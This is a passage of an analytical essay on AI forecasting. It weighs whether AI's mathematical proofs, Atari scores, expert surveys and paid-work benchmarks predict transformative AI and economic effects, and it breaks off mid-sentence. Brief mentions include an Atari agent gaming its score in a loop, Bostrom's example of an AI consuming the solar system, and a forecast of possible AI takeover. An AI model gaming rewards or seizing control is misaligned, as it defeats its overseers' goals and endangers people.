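The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) made the most detailed case for changing a forecast because of AI's progress in mathematics, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof, Patel wrote that AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers and would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

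Patel argues that current models are best at well-defined problems with checkable answers, where persistence and wide reading help. Much AI research is like this, since a laboratory can train a model with a new method and measure whether it improved. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, introduced in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes researchers could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. A system that tirelessly combined such ideas might have found it sooner.

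Patel expects that if AI can automate AI research, it will compress many years of progress into one, and the resulting systems will master other fields. AI's results in mathematics are much stronger evidence that AI can find new ideas than that these systems would master other fields. Patel also relies on reports from inside AI laboratories, which are more direct evidence about AI research than results in mathematics are.

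Checking an idea can be far more expensive in AI research than in mathematics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents must try 10,000 ideas to find a good one. Testing them all would cost $10,000 if each requires a $1 proof check, but $100 million if each requires a $10,000 training run. Researchers can save money with smaller runs, but some methods that help a small model don't help a large one. AI research resembles mathematics less when experiments are the main expense, unless AI also becomes very good at predicting which experiments are worth running.

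Patel has inferred too much from mathematics before. In 2023, Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won IMO gold would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson expected gold to be just one more benchmark, and Patel acknowledged in *Grant Sanderson* (2026) that Sanderson had been right. Patel's new argument is narrower because it relies on AI research as an intermediate step. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

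Yudkowsky was more alarmed by the Riemann proof. He said people had named this result in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Naming it in advance would avoid the problem of picking a striking benchmark afterwards. But in the best-known example, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to tackle the hypothesis. Bostrom uses it to illustrate how a harmless goal could have disastrous effects, not to estimate how capable an AI must be to find a proof.

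### The case against

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. They argued that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

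The Riemann proof illustrates their concern. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* (2026), Tao said that "we’ve learned almost nothing mathematically" from it and compared the work to strip-mining. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Once people aim at a proxy directly, it can stop being a good measure of the goal, as when an Atari agent collects points in a loop without playing the game as intended. For most of mathematical history, someone who proved a great theorem almost always understood why it was true, so a proof was good evidence of understanding. A proof is weaker evidence of understanding when a machine produces it in 17 million lines.

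Patel largely accepts this point about mathematics, but thinks it helps the argument about AI research, because a laboratory can benefit from a more efficient training method without knowing why it works. Patel responds similarly to the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Current systems solved a Millennium problem without that ability, so Patel doubts that rapid progress in AI requires it.

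This answer is reasonable for research aimed at a measurable target. It is less convincing for the claim that AI will match the best experts in every field, because many experts are valuable largely for choosing which problems to work on. The medallists' objection therefore has little effect on Patel's first step but weakens the step from AI research to every other field.

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the study of speedrunning records, disagrees about what automated research would achieve. In a debate on 27 November, published as Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years. In this scenario, AI keeps making AI research more efficient, with roughly fixed computing power and data, until many years of progress happen in a few months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures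 Project, the other participant, put the chance above 50%.

Their disagreement depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's efficiency takes 12 months and makes research twice as fast. If each further doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as much work, they take 9 months and about 7, so progress accelerates. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by AI would show that AI can do difficult research, but would give almost no information about how much more work each doubling needs. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, though that alone doesn't show which case applies.

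Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, by next year. On these forecasts, AI would succeed completely at games more than a decade before it could do every job. Even so, Erdil, a sceptic, still sees a fairly high probability of very rapid change after AI's mathematical results in 2026, with about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.

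Christiano's timeline is also much shorter than it was in 2022, but AI's progress in proving theorems may not be the main cause. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz presents Christiano's new predictions as a response to an outside evaluation of research at Anthropic. The predictions include a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

### Mathematics and Atari compared

| | EfficientZero on Atari, 2021 | Mathematics, 2025–2026 |
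|---|---|---|
| How people check success | Game score | Graders at the olympiad, Lean for major research proofs |
| System | Game-specific agent | Mostly general-purpose language models |
| Effort | A university team | Leading AI companies, with up to 10,000 agents on one problem |
| Nearest paid work | Robot control, which needed other methods | Programming and AI research |

As with games, the kind of system matters most in judging whether progress in mathematics predicts progress elsewhere, because a general-purpose model that proves theorems can also write software. But if a company trains such a model heavily on mathematics, it may become much better at mathematics than at other tasks. The abilities of general-purpose models can be very uneven. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tied on a broad index but were far apart on ARC-AGI-3.

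Mathematical results that can be checked automatically are easier to trust, but they are harder to generalise from. A Lean proof avoids the arguments over baselines and averages that make Atari scores hard to interpret. But checkable answers provide an almost unlimited supply of training signals, and DeepSeek-R1 used them to improve its accuracy on competition problems without human comparisons. Part of the speed of progress in mathematics therefore comes from an advantage that most jobs lack. A programmer can test within minutes whether code runs, while a manager may wait years to learn whether a strategy was right, and even then may not know why.

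Large spending makes it harder to attribute the pace of progress to better algorithms, but it also shows that a neglected field can become crowded quickly. Christiano described theorem proving as neglected in 2022. Four years later the largest AI companies were competing over it, even though the problems still paid almost nothing. They invested for other reasons, including prestige and the use of mathematics to train models to reason. This use in training gives mathematics a causal connection to valuable software that Atari 100k never had.

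Fast progress in a low-value domain is most informative when a general-purpose system achieves it without much training aimed at that domain, and when success requires an ability whose absence limits AI's use in paid work. Mathematics in 2026 meets the first condition only partly, since outsiders don't know how much of the training was mathematical. It meets the second for programming and perhaps for AI research, but there is little reason to think that a lack of mathematical ability is what limits AI in most other occupations.

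Forecasters can test Patel's argument before any economic transformation. If AI research is like mathematics, AI should match the best human AI researchers by about the end of 2028. If models keep proving famous theorems until then while people still choose most of the important experiments, AI research resembles mathematics less than Patel thought.

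## How forecasts about Atari, and forecasts built on it, turned out

Anyone who wants to use Atari scores to forecast something larger should first check how well people have forecast the scores themselves. Researchers and forecasting sites have recorded many Atari predictions since 2016, and enough of their target dates have passed to judge their accuracy.

### Brundage's forecasts of Atari scores

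Miles Brundage, who had urged forecasters to adjust AlphaGo's results for hardware, also tried simple extrapolation from Atari scores. In April 2016 he plotted the best mean and median scores so far and drew a straight line and an exponential curve through each. In May he predicted that the best median score would reach about 190–250% by the end of the year. In January 2017 he judged this about right, because the scores in two new DeepMind papers were near the bottom and top of his range.

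That verdict depended on which results he counted. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) put the 2016 record at about 150% for agents that used the same settings on every game and about 250% for agents tuned to each game. He excluded game-by-game tuning when he judged his 2017 forecasts, and by that rule his 2016 forecast was too high.

For 2017 he attached probabilities. The table shows the forecasts about Atari.

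| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median between 300% and 500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median between 400% and 500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| An agent matches A3C, a 2016 algorithm, with 5% of its data | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| An agent scores over 120% on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |

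The last column is used to calculate a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22 on all his 2017 forecasts, which also covered speech recognition, Go and StarCraft. His calculation included one forecast he had meant to leave out, and without it the score is 0.21. The five Atari forecasts average 0.19 and the other six 0.23. The difference is small, and two of the Atari forecasts concern the same median.

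The best median in 2017 was 434%, from a system called Ape-X that used far more computation and play than earlier agents. With resources comparable to those of 2016, the best was Rainbow's 223%. Marc Bellemare, who helped Brundage judge the forecasts, thought that none of the score forecasts would have come true if compute had been held constant. If the three forecasts about means and medians had counted as false, Brundage's overall score would have been about 0.30, worse than if he had given every forecast a 50% probability. His extrapolation predicted scores well because laboratories kept spending more, as they had in the years his trend line was based on, but it was a poor forecast of how fast algorithms would improve.

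Montezuma's Revenge had no comparable trend to extrapolate. One run in 2016 scored well over 120%, but researchers could not reproduce it reliably. Brundage concluded that he had relied too much on a few optimistic experts, and that his forecasts from quantitative trends did better than those based on expert opinion or excitement about a field. All his incorrect forecasts overestimated progress, though some of his forecasts had no upper limit and so could not have underestimated it.

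### The 2016 survey's Atari milestones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers about the future of AI. Each researcher estimated when a few of the survey's 32 specific tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to.

The combined forecast gave an even chance that by early 2025, or within 8.8 years, AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. It also gave an even chance that by early 2023, or within 6.6 years, AI would outperform novices on half of the games after only 20 minutes of practice.

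DeepMind announced Agent57 in March 2020. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, considered four doubts about whether it met the first milestone:

- The human scores might not have come from professional testers. They did for at least 49 of the games, but the testers had only about two hours of practice, and people had posted higher scores online for some games.
- Agent57 might have relied on game-specific knowledge. Grace thought it had not, under the likely meanings of that phrase.
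- Agent57 played 57 games, while the console had hundreds. But researchers had chosen 50 of the 57 at random from a list of 123, so a good laboratory could probably manage the others within a year.
- Someone might still find a flaw in the result. Grace suggested waiting a few weeks.

Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, but it is harder to say how early Agent57 was relative to the forecasts. In 2016, the typical respondent had given a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026, though only 19 people answered the version of the question that asked for the 10% date. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, combined the 2016 answers by another method and got a 50% chance by late 2033. Depending on the method, Agent57 was about five, six or more than 13 years early. In Zhang and colleagues' own survey, run in late 2019, the combined forecast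 was 2024. Agent57 appeared about six months after that survey.

The survey answers may also have contained little information specific to Atari. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists the typical answers. For beating professionals at all Atari games, these were 5, 10 and 15 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The typical answers were the same for six other tasks, including assembling any LEGO set and reading text aloud like a voice actor. Respondents may have chosen ten years as a convenient answer for tasks that seemed hard but possible.

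Later judges also disagreed about whether AI had met the milestone. Zhang and colleagues counted it as met, but the Rethink Priorities analysis and Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) did not. Alexander described the task as beating the best human players, which is much harder than beating the testers named in the survey. Agents were still far below the human world records on many games.

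EfficientZero came close to the 20-minute milestone without meeting it. It beat the reference human on 14 of 26 games, or 54%, but it had almost two hours of practice on each:

400,000 frames / 72,000 frames in 20 minutes = 5.6 times the allowance

The 26 games were also easier than average for AI, but a novice is a weaker opponent than a reference player who has had two hours of practice. EfficientZero made the milestone look much closer, but the published averages weren't enough to tell whether a laboratory could reach it within another year.

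### Whether other milestones also came early

If an early result on Atari were a sign of faster progress generally, other tasks in the same survey should also have been achieved early. The table makes a rough comparison using Alexander's article. It shows the date by which the typical respondent gave each task an even chance of being achieved, so some dates differ from the combined forecasts above. The last column is Alexander's judgment as of mid-2023, except for the disputed Atari result.

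| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professionals at all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | 2020, disputed |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not yet |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
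| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not yet |

Programming and transcription came early, as did Agent57, but telephone banking, laundry and the other three game tasks came late. The Rethink Priorities analysis also found that text generation and programming had progressed faster than the experts expected, while games and robotics had progressed more slowly. In 2023, someone who treated games as a leading indicator could have concluded that AI was ahead of schedule by looking at Agent57, or behind schedule by looking at Angry Birds.

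The amount of practice or data available seems to explain the results better than whether a task is a game. Agent57 had decades of simulated play for each game, and language models had enormous amounts of text and code. The 20-minute task allowed very little experience, and recordings of people folding laundry were scarce. Angry Birds is an exception because it is easy to simulate, though perhaps few laboratories cared about it. This is only a plausible explanation, since it rests on hindsight and a handful of tasks. If it is right, Agent57 and programming both came earlier than forecast because respondents underestimated what more computation and data could do.

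Researchers' forecasts of human-level AI barely moved after the Atari results. The surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a combined date of 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, although Agent57 and EfficientZero both appeared in between. By autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date had moved to 2047. The surveys reached different people, so not all of this change reflects researchers changing their minds. In the 2019 survey, forecasts of milestones had no significant correlation with forecasts of human-level AI, though each milestone had only about 37 answers on average.

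These respondents were unreliable judges of AI progress, so their indifference to Atari is weak evidence that Atari did not matter. In 2022 they gave an even chance that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, although the poker program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. In 2023 they gave an even chance that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's system proved the Navier–Stokes result three years later. The record on Atari 100k had not moved since 2024, so progress on Atari did not predict the proof.

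### Montezuma's Revenge and the date of "weakly general AI"

Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, used an Atari game in another way. A question opened there in January 2020 asked when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The original text of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* required a single system that could do four things:

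- pass a conversational test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell programs from people
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, using images of the pages
- learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

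The system also had to be unified enough that it could, for example, explain its answers or report on its progress in the game. This ruled out four specialised programs joined together. Metaculus later called such a system "weakly general AI".

A hundred hours is 21.6 million frames, which is 54 times the Atari 100k budget but only about a ninth of what DQN used. Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* (2022) noted that the best result on the game still missed some rooms and used 1.2 billion frames. That is more than 5,500 hours, or about 56 times the hundred-hour limit. The result came from Go-Explore, which also relied on restoring saved positions.

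Forecasters had underestimated the difficulty of this game before. The 2017 Metaculus question *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019. According to the 2022 essay, that date passed without a qualifying result. Over the same period, progress in StarCraft and programming came sooner than Metaculus users expected. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional StarCraft player in January 2019, six months earlier than they had forecast.

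According to Alexander, the estimate for the AGI question started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years and fell sharply again around April 2022. Many commenters attributed the second fall to Google's language model PaLM, which showed that more computing power still produced better models. A month later DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari, write captions and control a robot arm. However, no advance on Montezuma's Revenge explains the changes in the estimate, which also moved roughly in step with the estimate for a harder AGI question that had no Atari requirement. Users seem to have forecast general progress in AI more than performance on the exact tasks.

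By 2025 the estimated date was much nearer but had stopped moving steadily closer. Metaculus' estimate for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 21 October 2027 in February, 19 April 2027 in August, and 17 October 2027 at the end of October. The August forecast put half of the probability between January 2026 and June 2030. An earlier estimate had been 18 October 2025, according to the page for a separate prediction market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* One trader in that market bet against weak AGI by the deadline because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

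In February 2026, Blockchain News reported a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who thought AI had met every criterion except the Atari game. People quoted the date as a forecast of AGI, but if Mollick was right, it had become largely a forecast of when someone would show AI playing that game in the required way.

A question with several requirements is only as fast as the slowest of them. Suppose a model could already pass the Atari test, but each year there was only a 30% chance that someone would run it under the right conditions. The chance that nobody had done so after two years would be

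0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

Forecasters would then have to put the date about two years away even though no technical obstacle remained. The rules reduce this problem somewhat by also accepting a credible statement from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. But a company has little commercial reason to check whether its model can find every room in a game from 1984.

Montezuma's Revenge may not have been what kept the date in 2027. In August 2025, the estimate on a separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), was that AI would learn the game in less than 30 minutes of play by 28 February 2026. That was more than a year before the estimated date for weakly general AI, even though the weakly general AI question allowed 200 times as much play. Only 61 people had forecast on the Montezuma's Revenge question, compared with 1,674 on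 the other, and a specialised agent may have been enough to meet its terms. But if both groups were right, the requirement for a unified system or the conversational test was a larger obstacle than the game.

GPT-6 Astra's wins at NetHack and Portal in September 2026 could not satisfy the requirement, because it named Montezuma's Revenge. The requirement was presumably meant to test the ability to explore and plan when rewards are rare, and the wins are better evidence of that ability than a result on Montezuma's Revenge would be. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence still. The Metaculus date is most useful for forecasting transformative AI if one first checks which criterion is delaying it.

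### Extrapolating from what AI can already do

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, makes a broader argument that includes the problem with fixed lists of tasks. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks AI can already do to some extent. But he thinks it works badly for tasks AI can't do at all, and he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from those tasks.

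Erdil's main evidence is how often such forecasts missed the next kind of system. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation a computer might face. Neural networks soon made that unnecessary. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, and then AI began to generate text and images. Erdil also reproduces a table of AI's important abilities from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which leaves out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions.

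Brundage's Atari forecasts fit this distinction. The median score reflected games that agents could already play, and extrapolating it worked for a year. The forecast for Montezuma's Revenge, which no agent could reliably play well, failed. However, one failed forecast is little evidence, and this one was too optimistic, while Erdil warns mostly about forecasts that are too pessimistic.

Erdil proposes starting from the resources the human brain needs. He estimates that it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a person learns for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30:

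10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

The largest AI models passed this amount of training computation around 2023, so in his view what they lack is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations. AI developers have used perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ so far, and Erdil expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. If each tenfold increase is equally likely to produce the algorithm, starting from 10³⁰ gives

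3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong. He then says the true probability of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with extra computation.

This calculation uses no Atari scores, so a jump on Atari would change the result only if it revealed a better general learning algorithm. But the result depends on the starting point, since starting from 10²⁶ lowers the 20% to about 16%. The calculation also assumes that every tenfold increase is equally promising, which there is no strong reason to believe. Unlike Brundage's assumptions, these cannot be tested with a year of results.

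The best defence of extrapolation is that forecasters don't have to start from a list of tasks. The Metaculus users who changed their forecasts after PaLM were extrapolating a relationship between computing power and language model performance, which gave them a reason to expect new abilities without having to name them. Forecasters can also update a trend in a broad measure each year, so a mistaken assumption doesn't last for decades.

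People have also had some success with tasks that AI could not yet do. In 2016 no AI could write a good history essay, and the survey's typical forecast for when one would was 2023. In the Rethink Priorities analysis, the experts had a Brier score of 0.21 on the 32 tasks. Making their predicted waiting times 50% longer would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shuffling their forecasts among the tasks worsened it to 0.31, so they seem to have known something about which tasks would come first. But the forecasts in the 2022 survey were much worse. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which its respondents expected AI to achieve tasks and the actual order. The earlier survey's success may have been partly luck.

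### What a good record on Atari justifies

A forecaster who has predicted Atari scores well has earned only modest trust in their forecasts of next year's scores, and only if budgets and scoring rules keep changing as they did before. Brundage was right on four of five Atari forecasts, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 19% of the time if the forecasts were independent. If the two forecasts about the median count as one, he was right on three of four, and coin tosses would do at least that well 31% of the time.

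Accuracy in forecasting Atari progress is even weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. A good record might show that the forecaster is careful, that the trend is regular, or that laboratories are steadily increasing their spending. If the forecaster is careful, their forecasts on other subjects deserve more weight. Increased spending may affect other kinds of AI too, but forecasters can measure it directly. A regular trend in Atari scores can't be used to date transformative AI, because no Atari score corresponds to it.

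A milestone reached earlier than forecast is useful if it exposes a mistake that also affects other forecasts. If Agent57 was early because researchers had underestimated how much computation laboratories would buy, anyone whose forecast of language models relied on the same estimate should have revised that forecast in 2020. Forecasters could learn nothing about AI from Agent57's early arrival if survey respondents had chosen ten years because it was a convenient answer.

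## Whether benchmarks of paid work predict economic effects better

If Atari scores are a poor guide to transformative AI because nobody will pay an AI to play Atari, scores on paid work should be better. AI companies and outside researchers have built several benchmarks from such work, and results on them have improved very quickly. Economists have measured how much AI has changed output and hiring, so we can check the scores against real effects.

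### Freelance projects and professional tasks

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark mostly from jobs that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of past work, each with a brief, the files needed for the job and the finished product. After removing unsuitable samples and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

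An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Trained evaluators compare it with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of the projects private so that companies could not train on them.

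In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, which the company released in November 2026. The same table lists 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. The best of these scores almost doubled in about two months. Scores rose very quickly even though paid work has attracted far more effort than Atari ever did.

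The automation rate counts a $50 project the same as a $10,000 one. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, while the average cost was about $633. If all the projects that Fable 5.2 completed were in the cheaper half, their share of the total cost would be at most

0.413 × 200 / 633 ≈ 13%

Mazeika and colleagues proposed other measures that avoid this problem, such as the total price of the projects an agent completes. They left out work that requires talking to a client, doing anything physical or waiting months to see whether a marketing campaign succeeded, which probably makes the benchmark easier than freelancing as a whole. But they also left out back-end programming, which current models do well, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser.

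OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of the finished work, and scores had been rising roughly linearly over time.

Both papers appeared in autumn 2025, so a forecaster could have read at about the same time that AI was close to professional quality and that it failed at more than 97% of professional projects. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the kind of work. They say GDPval's tasks are common to many professions, such as writing, web searches and administration, whereas freelance projects are longer and include much more design, audio and video. In their view, GDPval showed that models could help people with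 their work, but not that models could complete whole projects alone.

OpenAI has since made a harder internal version from longer projects in fields such as consulting and finance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That gain is hard to interpret without the starting score. A rise from 40% to 46% would remove about a tenth of the failures, while a rise from 90% to 96% would remove more than half.

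Benchmarks of paid work also rank models differently. Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on freelance projects, but was slightly behind it in head-to-head ratings on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work in Anthropic's table. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks in areas such as programming and machine learning, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, METR fits a curve of the form

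log odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)

The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work. Kwa and colleagues put the longest horizon in 2025 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

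By spring 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. The Decoder reported an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. For Claude Opus 4.6 the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

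A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The difference is about 3.4 doublings of task length. An 80% chance corresponds to log odds of ln 4, or 1.39, so

β = 1.39 / 3.4 ≈ 0.41

Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the same curve held at 99% reliability, the horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks. The seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

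Doublings of the time horizon don't all represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

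For economic forecasts, the larger problem is the choice of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were new to the project, so they resembled new hires more than experienced employees. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

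Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons with records of real work inside AI companies. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from general benchmark scores give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because a specialist may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, so a task that METR would count as two hours might take an OpenAI engineer 12 minutes. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a three- to fourfold gap unexplained.

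In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some abilities was still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

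### Effects on software and jobs

Software is the best place to look for economic effects because programmers adopted AI early and keep detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

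| Measure | Increase after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

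In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each of them merged. Ten months later, they had almost reached the target. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. After strict adjustments for changes affecting everyone at the firm, He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI, so AI may not explain the whole doubling.

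The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence that they had not simply produced more bad code. However, each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The company had also made the number of pull requests its target and given staff unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper limit on what other companies could expect.

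The two studies are consistent. Demirer and colleagues found that pull requests rose to about 2.5 times their previous level but releases to only 1.3 times, so a company that doubles its pull requests may still ship few additional products.

Effects on employment are smaller still and harder to attribute to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it could not detect a fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to a November report by Head Topics, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

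These studies don't refute the Remote Labor Index, because they cover a period when scores were mostly much lower. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, and an employment study from August could not include the effects of a model released in November. Employment is also an ambiguous measure, since cheaper programming could lead companies to commission more software and keep their programmers. Still, the evidence so far gives no reason to expect a sixteenfold rise in a benchmark score to bring anything like a sixteenfold economic effect.

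### Why faster tasks don't mean equally faster work

Consider a team that spends 40% of its time writing code and 60% deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If AI makes the writing five times faster, the new total time is

0.60 + 0.40 / 5 = 0.68

and the whole process speeds up by

1 / 0.68 ≈ 1.5 times

Another fivefold increase in writing speed would raise this only to about 1.6, and instant writing would raise it to about 1.7. So a coding benchmark could show very large gains that the team would hardly notice.

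The other stages may also get slower. If review originally took 20% of the time and now takes twice as long because the team didn't write the code itself, the total becomes 0.88 of the original time, and the overall speed-up falls to 1.14 times.

Demirer and colleagues estimate how poorly extra code substitutes for human work at later stages. Their figure is an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage, with the two inputs weighted equally for illustration, this implies

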